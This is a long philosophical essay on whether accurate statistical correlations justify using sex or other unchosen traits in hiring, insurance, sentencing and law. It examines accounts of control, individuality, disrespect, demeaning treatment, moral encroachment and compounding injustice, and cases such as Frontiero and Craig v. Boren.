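According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moreau thinks people are more likely to have a right to this freedom when the burden comes from other people's assumptions than when it comes from their own choices, and that nobody has the right if respecting it would set back others' interests too far. This helps to separate the burglar from the woman and the atheist, because his burden comes from his own choice. The passengers' interests may also explain the case of the pilots. But some critics reply that a trait weighs on someone's every decision only if people treat them badly because of it in many parts of life. If so, the explanation depends on the group's low standing, and it does little to explain why a court would wrong a man by convicting him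 for being male.

### When an unchosen feature counts against someone's merit

Mogensen tries to save the idea behind the control test by stating it more narrowly. On this principle, it is wrong, unless something outweighs the wrong, to treat one person worse than another if three conditions hold:

1. The reason for the treatment includes a judgement that bears on what the person merits, and the decision-maker bases this judgement on some feature of the person.
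2. The decision-maker has sufficient reason to believe that the person is not responsible for having the feature.
3. The decision-maker has sufficient reason to believe that the person is not responsible for the fact that the feature counts against them.

The first condition limits the principle to judgements about things people do, such as exercising a skill or committing a crime. A director casting *A Raisin in the Sun* may look for a Black actor to play Ruth Younger, because passing over a white actor for the part implies nothing about how well she acts. We also do not judge a woman, in the relevant sense, when we guess that she is shorter than the man beside her.

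The third condition is meant to allow the use of suspect descriptions. If a victim describes a mugger as South Asian, the police will look for a South Asian man, and if the man they stop is the mugger, he is responsible for that. Mogensen argues that unless other evidence clears him, the police do not have sufficient reason to think he isn't responsible. This argument works better when few people fit the description than when many do. If 500 South Asian men live nearby, the police have excellent reason to think that any particular one of them is not the mugger, so a policy of stopping them all seems to meet the third condition.

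The principle clearly counts against convicting a man for being male. It may not cover the employer who expects women to take more leave, one of the central examples in the sex rejoinder. Taking leave is something people do, but it is not obviously a matter of merit, and Mogensen accepts that employers may sometimes allocate jobs on other grounds without being unfair. The employer could say that she thinks equally well of both applicants' abilities and wants someone who will be at work.

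Mogensen says the accepted cases are slightly unfair but justified. When an insurer charges Frank more than Maya only because he is a man, Mogensen thinks this is somewhat unfair to Frank, though other considerations can make it permissible. The same could be true of age limits. This position is reasonable and fits the mixed feelings many people have about car insurance. But it makes control one consideration to weigh against others, rather than what separates fair criteria from unfair ones. By itself, it does not explain why we should reject a sixty-six-year-old pilot's complaint and uphold a female applicant's. Mogensen agrees that the principle does not explain why some uses of unchosen traits are so much worse than others, and looks for the explanation in the wider pattern of injustice they belong to.

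### What it means to treat people as individuals

Hinsch describes a well-qualified, ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving work to raise children. Her employer hesitates to promote her because more women than men of her age give up promising careers for their families. She is more likely to say that she is not like that, and that the firm should treat her as an individual, than to mention control.

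Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, examines this complaint through a 1965 protest in Philadelphia. The managers of Dewey's, a hamburger restaurant, told their staff not to serve some rowdy young gay customers, and the staff began turning away anyone who looked gay. More than 150 people joined a sit-in, and a gay rights group called the Janus Society handed out leaflets saying it was concerned with an individual's worth and behavior. As Beeghly reads the leaflet, the objection would stand even if gay customers had been rowdier on average, because Dewey's should have thrown out people who misbehaved and served the rest.

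The simplest interpretation is that it is wrong to judge people by the groups they belong to. Beeghly thinks this leads to what she calls the problem of absurdity. A five-year-old who has lost her mother in a supermarket sees an adult in uniform and expects this person to work there and help her. She has judged a stranger by the group they seem to belong to, and she may be mistaken, but she has done nothing wrong. If all such judgements were wrong, hers would be too, along with those of the staff at Dewey's.

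It would also condemn most inferences from a person's own behaviour, since those rest on generalisations too, as Hinsch showed with personal records. In *What It Means to Respect Individuality*, Liu and Liang (2020) give the example of hearing someone call another person "sweetie", which suggests that the two are a couple only because people who talk that way usually are.

Beeghly argues against the idea that the wrong is to treat someone *merely* as one of a type, without being willing to revise the judgement. The child would surely change her mind if the adult turned out to be another shopper, but the staff at Dewey's might also have been willing to see their customers differently if they had met them elsewhere, and this would not have made it right to turn them away. Similarly, an employer's willingness to change her mind is of little use to an applicant she has already rejected.

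### Using all the information

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen avoids the absurdity with a different definition. You treat someone as an individual when you use all the relevant information reasonably available to you, statistical or not, in deciding how to treat them. The lost child meets this definition because she knows nothing about the adult except the uniform.

The definition identifies a real fault in many decisions based on sex. *Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges*, an article on indirect discrimination, gives the example of a 52-year-old mother of three, who is extremely unlikely to need parental leave. An employer who turns her down because women take more leave has ignored her age, which is probably on her application form. The removal firm that hires only men makes a similar mistake, because it could easily have asked the women to lift something.

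But when sex adds information to everything else the decision-maker knows, this definition supports using sex and so doesn't help the critic. In the example where 92% of the accused men at the scene and 70% of the women were guilty, a court that ignored sex would, by this definition, fail to treat the defendants as individuals, because it would leave out relevant information. The same is true of the professor who refuses to adjust exam marks for sex, although many people would say that refusing is what treats the students as individuals.

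One of Beeghly's two other objections concerns a man who rides a bus past the protest at Dewey's and thinks the protesters are degenerates. He grew up in a closed sect, knows nothing that contradicts his view and cannot get off the bus to find out more. The more sheltered we make him, the better he satisfies the definition, yet he still seems to wrong the protesters.

Her other, more fundamental objection is that Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of treating someone as an individual also applies to objects. Suppose Fatima forms an opinion about a cup in her cupboard without using all the information she has. By this definition, she has failed to treat the cup as an individual, but she has not wronged it. If the same carelessness would wrong a person, the reason must be something about people that the definition leaves out. Lippert-Rasmussen can agree with much of this, because he does not think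 failing to treat someone as an individual is wrong in itself. He thinks discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does.

### Giving weight to people's choices

In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), the philosopher and legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson argues that we owe people a kind of respect for being individuals, and that this does not require us to avoid generalising. According to Beeghly, his account has two conditions. The first is that we must give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has used their autonomy to shape their life, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. The second is that when we judge what someone has chosen or will choose, we must not disparage their ability to choose for themselves.

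Beeghly illustrates the second condition with a guest at a party who expects a woman to pick up a baby. If he thinks biology makes women love babies, he treats her as if she had no choice. If he only thinks most women like babies, he allows that she may be an exception, and he does not disparage her even if he is wrong.

On this account, the ambitious young woman has a good complaint if her firm ignored evidence of her choices, such as moving cities for the job or turning down easier work elsewhere. The account also helps explain why the age limit for pilots is acceptable, which control alone could not do. An airline that grounds pilots at sixty-five is judging their eyes and reflexes, which people mostly do not shape by their choices, so it ignores little that Eidelson wants it to consider.

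Eidelson's two conditions give less satisfactory results in a criminal court. Suppose the court knows nothing about the accused men and women except their sex. It has no evidence of how any of them has lived, so it cannot be giving that evidence too little weight. If it believes only that men choose to commit more crimes, it does not disparage anyone's ability to choose. It could then convict every man and still satisfy both conditions. The first condition also gives the court a reason to consider prior convictions, because they are evidence of how someone has chosen to live, even though a trial is where people are most reluctant to use them. A job test falls between sex and prior convictions, since a score reflects both talent and practice.

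Beeghly objects that the man on the bus can satisfy Eidelson's conditions too. He has no access to the protesters' life stories, and he blames them for choosing badly, so he does not doubt their capacity to choose. The example matters more for a general theory of stereotyping than for the correlation defence, which is about accurate generalisations. It also does not refute Eidelson, who never claimed that all wrongful discrimination fails to treat people as individuals. Beeghly concludes that the complaint about not being treated as an individual can be sound in some cases but always depends on a more basic moral objection, which for Eidelson is disrespect.

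### Disrespect without dislike

Does an employer disrespect anyone if she considers applicants' sex only because it helps her predict more accurately who will stay? She does not dislike women, and she would gladly hire one who was certain to stay.

Alexander (1992) argued in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong* that discrimination can be wrong, apart from its effects, when it rests on a false judgement that some people have less moral worth than others. An employer who believes that women take more leave need not think that they matter less, so on this early theory of disrespect, her belief alone does not show disrespect.

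The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample by Lippert-Rasmussen, which supposes that animals have the same moral status as humans. One experimenter performs painful experiments on animals because he falsely believes that they matter less. Another knows that they matter equally and does the same. The first does not seem more disrespectful than the second, so the false belief cannot be what makes the experiments disrespectful. Alexander later gave up the theory for a different reason. He came to think that an agent's motives do not affect whether an act is permissible. Someone who saves a drowning man for a reward has still acted permissibly, even if we think less of them for it.

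For Eidelson, disrespect lies in how a decision-maker deliberates. To respect people as equals, we have to try to find out their interests and give those interests the same weight as anyone else's, unless something justifies a difference. Both experimenters fail to do this. So does an employer who fires a woman out of dislike, even if she finds a better job the next day and never learns why she lost the old one.

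We can use this account to test the employer who cares only about accuracy. Suppose a period of leave costs her £20,000 and women are ten percentage points more likely than men to take one. Hiring a woman then costs her £2,000 more on average. If she would also reject a man who would cost her an extra £2,000 for some other reason, such as moving expenses, she is giving the woman's interest in the job as much weight as his. If she would overlook the extra £2,000 for a man, she is discounting the woman's interest, however accurate her figures are.

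A decision-maker can use sex to improve accuracy without disrespecting anyone in Eidelson's sense, but good intentions are not enough. An employer who believes a false statistic because it suits her may be at fault for believing it. And if the removal firm could give each woman a five-minute lifting test but refuses, this suggests that it values her interest in the job less than five minutes of its time.

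A court that convicts only men can pass the same test. In the example where 760 of the 800 accused men were guilty, the court might be equally willing to convict a woman who was 95% likely to be guilty. It would then give men's and women's interests equal weight and still send 40 innocent men to prison for being male. Someone who thinks those men have a complaint about the use of their sex needs a different explanation of that complaint.

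Eidelson accepts a similarly uncomfortable result about racial profiling by the police. According to Mogensen, Eidelson concedes that there might be no substantial moral objection to such profiling if it were accurate, unprejudiced, secret and entirely harmless, though he does not think there is a persuasive case for secret profiling in the real world. The philosopher David Boonin says that virtually everybody who opposes racial profiling thinks it would be wrong even if it were secret.

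### Decisions that demean

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman thinks a decision can be wrong because of what it expresses, whatever the decision-maker intended. Because employers have long treated women as inferior on the basis of sex, rejecting a woman for her sex can convey that she has a lower status, in a way that rejecting someone for the number of syllables in their surname cannot. Hellman thinks a decision is wrong in this way only if the decision-maker also has power over the person, as an employer does over an employee.

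This view is more critical of the employer who wants only accuracy. Her figures may be correct and her motives innocent, but neither changes the history that gives her decision its meaning. Anyone defending the decision would have to show that hiring by sex does not demean women in that setting, and the correlation alone would not show this.

The view also explains some differences between criteria. Setting a minimum age for driving does not demean the young, because they will soon be old enough. An insurer that charges young men more implies that they drive badly, but hardly that they are second-class citizens. Failing a job test may be disappointing without being degrading. Prior convictions are a harder case, because a firm that refuses to employ anyone with a record may well treat former prisoners as permanently inferior, while a judge who considers the same record when setting bail might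 not.

The male defendant is the hardest case for Hellman's account. Courts have no comparable history of treating men as inferior to women, so convicting him because of his sex may not demean him. On this account, as on the view that discrimination must burden a disadvantaged group, he can complain only that he was innocent.

Other objections concern the account itself. The philosopher Sophia Moreau argues that a male student can demean a female classmate by keeping her out of a study group because of her sex, even though he has no power over her. Secrecy is also a problem because, as Mogensen notes, it is unclear how a practice nobody knows about can send a demeaning message, and rejected applicants rarely learn why they were turned down.

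It is also unclear why the meaning of a decision should matter apart from its motives and effects. If a tourist uses a slur without knowing it is one, and nobody is hurt, it is hard to see what was wrong with it. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni replies that demeaning treatment causes a harm of its own, because people need others to recognise the value of who they are, but this makes the wrong depend partly on harm.

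### When the stakes are moral

Some philosophers think the problem begins with what people are willing to believe, before anyone makes a decision. In a case they often discuss, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his Washington club in 1995 when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black men in the club may well have been staff, so the statistics could have supported her assumption that he was too, but she still seems to have wronged him.

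One explanation is moral encroachment, the view that how much evidence we need before we may believe something depends partly on the moral stakes. Rima Basu argues that beliefs about people can wrong them even when statistics seem to support those beliefs, and that we should therefore require stronger evidence for them. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger focuses on accepting a claim, which means taking it for granted in thought and action. Someone can be 90% confident that a man works at the club without accepting that he does, and can politely ask him whether he works there.

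The stakes could matter here as they do when a court weighs wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals. If wrongly accepting a claim is *c* times as bad as wrongly failing to accept it, one should accept it only when its probability is above *c*/(1 + *c*). If mistaking a guest for a servant is ten times as bad as failing to recognize a servant, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, so a statistic of nine in ten falls just short.

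Georgi Gardiner objects that moral stakes do not change how likely a claim is to be true, so they should not affect whether the evidence supports believing it. In Gardiner's view, beliefs of this kind usually fail by ordinary standards of evidence. If most Black men in a club are staff, it follows that a particular one probably is, but not that he is. The woman also overlooked better evidence, since the club's attendants wore uniforms. If Gardiner is right, we can criticise her without assuming that morality changes how much evidence is enough.

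Even if Gardiner is wrong, moral encroachment may not apply to many of the decisions in dispute. An insurer can set Frank's premium on the belief that men as a group cost more to insure, without believing that Frank drives badly. A bail judge can act on a 30% risk without believing that the defendant will reoffend. The same is true of an employer who compares the average cost of leave for men and women.

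Verdicts are a better fit, because a court that convicts someone does accept that they are guilty. But a higher threshold applies to all evidence of guilt, including a prior conviction, and a strong enough correlation will meet it. In the court where 95% of the accused men were guilty, being male would meet the 91% threshold. One could reply that the stakes are higher when a generalisation repeats an old insult or when the same people keep suffering from the mistakes. That would help explain why the inference about Franklin was worse than an inference from age, and why people are warier of generalisations about women's careers than about young men's driving. However, this explanation relies on how society already treats the group.

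## Where the correlation comes from and whom it burdens

The way society has treated women may explain why some generalisations about their careers are true, as well as why they offend people. If firms have long paid men more than women, a couple with a new baby loses less money when the mother takes the leave, so sex predicts who takes leave partly because of how firms have paid their workers.

The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon saw that this is a problem for anyone who defends a criterion by its accuracy. Hellman's *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* applies her point to an American law that preferred men to women as administrators of a dead person's estate. When the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1971, men were probably more likely to have the financial skills for the work. In a more sexist country, where women had even less access to education, sex would have predicted those skills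 better, but the law would hardly have been fairer.

### Why sex predicts the target

Hellman concludes that we should ask why sex predicts the target as well as how accurately it does so. According to her principle against compounding injustice, the fact that an action would compound an earlier injustice is a reason not to do it. A court deciding whether the state may use sex as a predictor would apply the principle in two steps:

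1. Ask whether past injustice connected with sex plausibly explains the correlation between sex and the target.
2. If it does, ask whether using sex would compound that injustice.

If both answers are yes, using sex as a criterion is presumptively wrong, and the state needs a strong justification for it. If either answer is no, this objection does not apply, though another may, such as that the practice demeans women.

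Hellman explains "compounding" with two victims of violence. Charles suffered abuse as a child, which left him prone to violent outbursts, and he is now in prison. A parole board counts the abuse against him because people with his history reoffend more often. Barbara is a victim of domestic violence, and a life insurer charges her more because battered women are more likely to die in the coming year. Both predictions are accurate, and neither institution caused the abuse. For Hellman, they still compound it because they add to the harm it has already done and involve themselves in it by treating it as a reason for their decisions. The objection to compounding can be outweighed, since Charles might attack someone if released, and other customers would pay more if Barbara paid less.

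We can test whether injustice is what troubles us here by imagining another customer who has the same risk of death because of an inherited heart condition. If charging her more seems just as harsh, we are troubled because insurers make unlucky people pay for their bad luck, and it matters little that Barbara's bad luck was someone else's crime. Lippert-Rasmussen makes a related argument in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, that the principle gets at least some of its appeal from a different duty, proportionality.

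Hellman finds some support for her intuition in research by the sociologist Barbara Kiviat, who studied how policymakers decided whether car insurers could use credit scores. The scores predict claims. Policymakers approved of using them if they thought people who are careless with money also drive carelessly. They disapproved if they thought poor people have bad credit because they are poor, and claim for small repairs that richer drivers pay for themselves. Evidently the cause of the correlation mattered to them. But they may have been distinguishing carelessness from misfortune, which would support the view that people should pay only for what they can control as much as it supports Hellman's view.

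### Dependent spouses and push-ups

Hellman's main legal example is *Frontiero v. Richardson*, a 1973 Supreme Court case. Members of the American armed forces could claim an allowance for a dependent spouse. A serviceman received it for his wife automatically, while a servicewoman had to prove that her husband depended on her. The rule used sex as a proxy for having a dependent spouse, and the proxy was probably reliable.

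The Court struck the rule down, partly because it thought sex was too poor a predictor of dependency. It pointed out that 41.5% of married women had jobs, but did not ask whether that was true of servicemen's wives. Hellman finds this reasoning strained, because sex and dependency were strongly correlated. In her own explanation, injustice plausibly caused the correlation, since employers had kept women out of many jobs and people expected a wife to stop working when she had children and to move when her husband's work required it. The rule then made it harder for a woman to claim part of the pay package that came with one of the jobs she could get. Hellman claims that her principle justifies the result better than the judges' reasons do, not that they reasoned this way.

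The FBI and military colleges have required fewer push-ups or chin-ups from women than from men. Sex predicts how many push-ups someone can do, just as it predicted dependency, but injustice is a much less likely cause of this correlation. Hellman allows that injustice may have contributed, since women may have had less encouragement to build strength, and institutions may have chosen to test what men do best. Even so, a lower standard for women probably does not compound any injustice, because it lets more of them in.

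Her principle is less helpful in judging the case of the man who fails. Suppose the standard is 30 push-ups for men and 15 for women, and he manages 25. If the target is general fitness, he has little to complain about, because 25 push-ups from a man may indicate worse fitness than 15 from a woman. If the target is the strength to drag a colleague out of a burning car, he has shown more of it than some of the women who passed, and a single standard would be fairer. We can't determine which target is right from the history of the correlation.

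### Sex and violent crime

Violent crime is a harder test. If biology explained why men commit more of it, that would count against injustice as the explanation. Hellman reports that the evidence on testosterone and violence is conflicting, so biology cannot settle whether injustice is the cause. Families and schools may instead raise boys in ways that make some of them violent. But she doubts that every difference in how people raise boys and girls is unjust, and she calls her provisional answer "equivocal".

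Even if injustice is the cause, a court must ask whether using sex would compound it, and Hellman thinks this depends on how a risk assessment uses sex. The formula may count being male as a predictor of reoffending, or designers may include sex in a program's training data and let the program determine whether it improves predictions. Both uses tend to benefit women, who reoffend less. A different method compares women only with other women and men only with other men, as the instrument in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis* did. A woman who is more likely to reoffend than most women but less likely than most men will look fairly risky when ranked among women, but might look safe when ranked among everyone.

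Most injustice connected with sex has harmed women. Hellman therefore concludes that separate comparison groups are more likely to compound injustice and could be impermissible. Using sex as a direct predictor may even help to undo injustice, and she would treat it as presumptively permissible.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with her treatment of Charles's case. Her two steps concern the injustice that produced the correlation. If boys become violent because of an unjust upbringing, the men themselves are among its victims. A board that keeps a man in prison longer because he is male then treats him much as the other board treated Charles. Hellman gets the opposite result by considering injustice against women in general. Such injustice may be a good reason to favour women, but that reason does not depend on why sex predicts violence.

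### Harm to groups and their standing

One can also object to a practice because of its future effects. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that inequality does more harm when it follows a trait such as race or sex, because people begin to treat the trait as a sign of ability and those who have it adjust to what they expect.

Suppose a course costs £3,000 and teaches skills that earn people an extra £10,000, but employers cannot see the skills until they have hired someone. If employers hire 80% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, the course is worth £8,000 on average to a man and £2,000 to a woman, so only men can expect to earn back the fee. Employers who prefer men will then be right that men are better trained, even if the two sexes started out equally able.

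Eidelson's objection would apply even to an employer who knew exactly who would do the job best, if the people she chose were disproportionately white and male. It also suggests why using race might be worse than using sex. Black and white Americans often live in different neighbourhoods and have separate social networks, so one person's bad luck reduces the opportunities of others in the group. Women mostly grow up in the same homes as men, so this part of the argument applies to them much less. The survey respondents who accepted the use of sex in sentencing more readily than the use of race may have had something like this in mind.

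Several other accounts also depend on the group's position, though they disagree about what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Lippert-Rasmussen, discrimination is wrong because it harms people, and harm matters more when it falls on those who are already badly off. Much of the harm is cumulative, since thousands of rejected applications affect the position of women in society even though a single one hardly does.

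Moreau thinks discrimination can further lower the standing of a subordinate group. Such a group has less power and authority than others, and people take its complaints less seriously and censure its members more. Society is also organized around the dominant group's needs, which makes everyone else's needs look abnormal. The employer who worries about leave is a good example. If promotion depends on working without a break from twenty-five to forty-five, maternity leave looks like a defect in the employee, though the defect could equally be in the career structure.

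The legal theorist Tarunabh Khaitan explains what discrimination law is for, not what makes discrimination immoral. He thinks the law aims to reduce the gaps in advantage between groups so that their members can be freer and better off, without placing undue burdens on employers and others. A law with that aim could reasonably forbid a practice that would wrong no one if it were legal.

These accounts all support an objection to the employer who rejects women because they take more leave. They support a much weaker objection to the insurer who charges young men more, which fits the common view that the premium is acceptable. Their weakness is that hiring one woman would leave women's position in society almost exactly the same, so it is hard to see how a single employer could be responsible for it. One might also think that reducing inequality between groups is the state's job, not that of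 each firm filling a vacancy.

### One odd rule and many identical ones

Suppose one firm refuses to hire anyone born in a pink hospital. The people it turns away can apply to other firms. If every firm had the rule, those people could not find work anywhere, and landlords and banks would soon want to know where people were born. Birth in a pink hospital would then be socially salient and would mark a disadvantaged group, even though nobody had ever disliked people from pink hospitals.

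The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Creel and Hellman's argument about shared scoring systems with a borrower called Jamila. A bank's records happen to include several Jamilas who did not repay their loans, so its program gives the next Jamila a lower score. Every other bank may turn her away too, even if the banks buy different programs, because the designers may have trained all the programs on the same records.

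By Creel and Hellman's reasoning, a job test could also become objectionable if every employer used it. In the example of 1,000 applicants, 60 of the 540 able ones fail the test. If a second employer used an equally accurate test with unrelated errors, only about seven able applicants would fail both. If both employers hired only men, they would both reject the same 60 able women.

If only one firm in the country hired by sex, the argument could not show what is wrong with its doing so. The argument also counts against any criterion that enough employers use, including a university degree. So it explains why using sex as a criterion is usually worse than using a particular test, but it does not show that sex is an unfair criterion in itself.

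Exclusion is more serious for people who cannot show that they are exceptions. The philosopher Grant points out that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. A poor woman who would repay a loan may live in a neighbourhood where many people default, and she may have nothing to show the bank that distinguishes her from her neighbours. Grant calls this problem evidentiary unfairness.

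Some people can't easily prove that they differ from their group's average. This weakens a common defence of group statistics, that a decision-maker may start from the average because anyone can prove they are different. A servicewoman with a dependent husband could at least show the armed forces the couple's accounts. A woman applying for a job has no similar document to prove that she won't take leave, while a man with the same plans doesn't have to prove anything. The best evidence of her commitment might be a string of demanding jobs, but earlier employers may have refused her those jobs because they had the same doubt.

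### Unknown and mixed causes

Often nobody knows why sex predicts something. Hellman requires only a plausible explanation with some evidence for it. However, she sometimes asks whether injustice is a plausible cause and sometimes whether it is the *most* plausible one, and the two tests can give different answers when a correlation has several causes.

Women might take more leave than men because they need to recover from childbirth, because more of them want to be at home with a baby, and because they earn less than their partners. For the employer in the earlier example, hiring a woman costs £2,000 more on average. If unfair pay accounts for four of the ten percentage points by which women are more likely to take leave, she might offer to ignore £800 of the difference and count the other £1,200 against each woman. But she could not measure the shares with any confidence, and an employer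 who wanted to use sex as a criterion would be tempted to find that the unjust share was small. These problems favour the less demanding version of Hellman's test, in which plausible injustice is enough to put the burden of justification on whoever wants to use sex. That version will sometimes exclude sex even when the main cause of the correlation was innocent.

Age is an easier case, because eyesight and reflexes get worse with age whether or not anyone has treated older people unjustly. The principle is therefore compatible with the age limit for pilots, while the control test is not.

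Criminal records are a much less clear case. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice whose effects the data record accurately. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will have more arrests for the same behaviour, and anyone who uses arrests to measure crime will overestimate how much crime they commit. Better data could correct this. But if discrimination has left people poor and poverty has led some of them to steal, their records may be accurate. Better data would not help then, and only an objection like Hellman's would still apply.

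### How much the principle rules out

Aliyah went to a poorly funded school because the state had distributed school funding unjustly. She did not learn the skills that employers want, so an employer turns her down. He does not care where she went to school, but Hellman thinks he still compounds the injustice, because he acts on its immediate effects and chooses the hiring criteria himself.

If she is right, the objection to using sex as a criterion also applies to a job test, at least when applicants have had unequal schooling. Eidelson's argument has a similar result, since he expects accurate selection by merit to reproduce existing patterns of inequality. A defender of F could reasonably complain that these arguments would rule out almost every criterion.

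Hellman can reply that she is offering a reason that others can outweigh. A hospital has a very good reason not to employ a nurse who cannot calculate a dose, even if bad schooling is to blame. The case for hiring by sex is usually weaker, because being a woman does not in itself affect anyone's work, whereas Aliyah's lack of skill would affect hers. This reply seems right, but it makes the test fairer than sex because the test bears more directly on the work, and that difference does not come from the principle against compounding injustice.

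The principle also fits Aliyah better than it fits the woman in the usual version of the sex rejoinder. Aliyah lacks the skills because of an injustice she suffered. The woman whom the removal firm rejects can lift the loads. Even if past injustice made other women weaker, it may not have affected her, and then the firm is not adding to an injustice she suffered. Hellman recognises the problem and suggests two possible answers. One is that if injustice caused the correlation, every woman was at least at risk of suffering it. The other is that the duty is part of a wider duty to make society fair, so it does not matter whether this particular woman was a victim. The second answer brings Hellman close to Eidelson's view, and it no longer identifies a personal wrong to the woman.

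Lippert-Rasmussen calls Hellman's basic idea "intuitively appealing" in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, but he finds enough problems in her formulation to propose several amendments.

### When the burden falls on men

Accounts that depend on a group's disadvantage imply that a man convicted for being male has no complaint about the use of his sex. They fit the finding by Feess and colleagues that people judge the same treatment more harshly when the victim is a woman. But people who judge it less harshly when the victim is a man may still think it wrong.

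Men have won many of the leading American sex discrimination cases, so Hellman needs to account for them. One case concerned a state nursing school in Mississippi that admitted only women, when women were earning 94% of the state's nursing degrees. She argues that men who wanted to be nurses had suffered from the idea that nursing was women's work, and that the school compounded this injustice. A similar history is harder to find for peaceful men accused of violence. She adds that a man may have the right to challenge a rule in court even if the rule is unlawful because it compounds injustice against women. This doesn't seem to help the male defendant either, because convicting him does not obviously compound any injustice against women.

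Lippert-Rasmussen's concern for the worse off may do better. Men as a group are not badly off, but many men in criminal courts are. Still, their disadvantage is a reason for leniency towards poor defendants of either sex, and it would apply equally if the court had convicted them on a bad chemical test.

Moreau recognises more than one way of failing to treat people as equals, and only one depends on a group's low standing. Another is to deny people a basic good, meaning something they need in order to be full and equal participants in society and to be seen as such by others. Freedom from imprisonment is surely a basic good, so a man can complain of being denied it whatever standing men have as a group. But an innocent man loses the same good if a witness makes an honest mistake.

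Saying that courts should never treat people differently on the basis of an irrelevant trait does not answer the correlation defence, because its defenders argue that sex *is* relevant to guilt. This rule might seem simpler, and it would protect men and women equally. As Moreau points out in *Faces of Inequality*, it also implies that a university wrongs a white student by rejecting him for his race, and for the same reason that it would wrong a Black student, even if rejecting him is the only way to improve the position of a disadvantaged minority.

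Di Bello and O'Neil's argument about unequal risk fits the male defendant's case better than any of these, because he can object to the extra risk without claiming that society treats men badly. The woman who loses a job may have the same kind of complaint, as well as one about the position of women. That would explain why her case seems worse without implying that his is acceptable.

### Discrimination that harms nobody

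Accounts based on harm have trouble with a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An employer fires a woman because of her sex. He convinces everyone that her work was poor, nobody ever discovers his motive, and she finds a better-paid job. The position of women in general does not worsen, but most people would still say that he wronged her.

Lippert-Rasmussen can answer that the employer has shown a bad character but has not acted impermissibly. Thomsen (2023), in *No Disrespect*, also thinks we can explain the reaction to such cases without supposing that disrespect is what makes discrimination bad. Others look for a harm that the case description leaves out. She did lose that job, for example, but if that is enough, every act of discrimination is wrong to some degree simply because it disadvantages someone. Shu Ishida suggests that the firing frustrated her reasonable preference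 not to suffer discrimination. But we would need to know why the preference is reasonable, and it would be circular to answer that discrimination is harmful.

The case is less of a problem for a harm-based account of the correlation defence, because much of the reaction to it probably comes from the employer's sexism. Suppose instead he has nothing against women but turns one down because of accurate figures about leave. She never learns why, takes a better job the next day, and no other woman is affected. Many people would find it much harder to say what he did wrong.

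Thomsen makes this harder still with an example in which two people discriminate in exactly the same way for the same statistical reasons. One also believes that members of the group have a lower moral status, but the belief doesn't affect what he does. Thomsen thinks it would be very strange to call his discrimination disrespectful and the other person's respectful.

The philosopher Richard Arneson offers another reply, which applies the test of harm to rules rather than single acts. An employer who rejects a woman because of the figures for leave cannot know that she will find something better tomorrow, and usually she will not. If employers used sex as a criterion whenever they expected it to do no harm, they would often be mistaken, in some cases because they had an interest in believing it harmless. A rule against using sex could therefore prevent more harm than case-by-case judgement,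 even though it would also forbid some decisions that hurt nobody. The same reply helps with the case of an employer whose single decision makes no visible difference to the position of women, because the rule would apply to every employer.

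## How courts have treated sex as a predictor

American law generally forbids using sex, with exceptions. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat a worker differently because of sex, and the Fourteenth Amendment, which promises everyone "the equal protection of the laws", limits what governments may do. Most laws treat some people differently from others, and courts usually ask only whether the state had a rational basis for the distinction. Laws that classify people by race get strict scrutiny, under which the state must have a compelling purpose and no way to achieve it without using race. Laws that treat men and women differently get intermediate scrutiny, under which they must serve an important objective and be "substantially related" to achieving it. Statistics bear on this relation, which lawyers call "fit".

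### Young men and weak beer

The test case is the Supreme Court's *Craig v. Boren* (1976), which concerned an Oklahoma law that let women buy beer containing 3.2% alcohol at eighteen but made men wait until twenty-one. The state said it wanted safer roads, so the law used being a young man as a proxy for drink-driving. According to the Court, police had arrested 2% of men and 0.18% of women aged eighteen to twenty for that offence. The Court accepted the aim but struck down the law, calling the fit between sex and drink-driving "unduly tenuous".

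An elevenfold difference sounds like strong evidence. To see why it isn't, suppose there are 100,000 people of each sex.

| | Arrested | Not arrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Women | 180 | 99,820 | 100,000 |
| Total | 2,180 | 197,820 | 200,000 |

A ban on selling beer to the men covers 92% of the people arrested. It also covers 98,000 men who were not arrested, so its predictive value is 2%. The Court called this "a correlation of 2%", but the correlation coefficient, phi, is about 0.09. The eleven-to-one ratio of men's to women's arrest rates doesn't measure how common the offence is. It would be the same if police had arrested one man in a thousand and one woman in eleven thousand.

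Being male has a higher likelihood ratio here (1.85) than F had in the imaginary court (1.28). But that ratio multiplies tiny odds, because only about 1% of the whole group had been arrested. Even if every person arrested had been a man, phi would have been only 0.10.

Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought that fit was the wrong thing to measure. If Oklahoma had barred everyone under twenty-one from buying the beer, as every state now does, the rule's predictive value would have been about 1%, half that of the rule for men. Yet the Court said the state could choose any age if it treated the sexes alike. Rehnquist thought equality depended on whether young men were enough of a hazard, compared with young women, to justify treating them differently, and that they plainly were.

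This objection shows that low predictive value can't by itself explain why the law was unfair to men. Both rules stop a sober nineteen-year-old man from buying beer, but only Oklahoma's gives him the complaint that a woman who is no safer than he is can buy it.

The majority made a better argument in a footnote. Studies had found that Jews and Italian Catholics had the lowest rates of problem drinking, so if a state could decide who may buy alcohol from statistics alone, it could favour these groups over everybody else. This is the sex rejoinder applied to religion and ethnicity. It works against anyone who thinks correlation is enough to make a criterion fair, although Oklahoma could have replied that sex is a less objectionable criterion than ethnicity.

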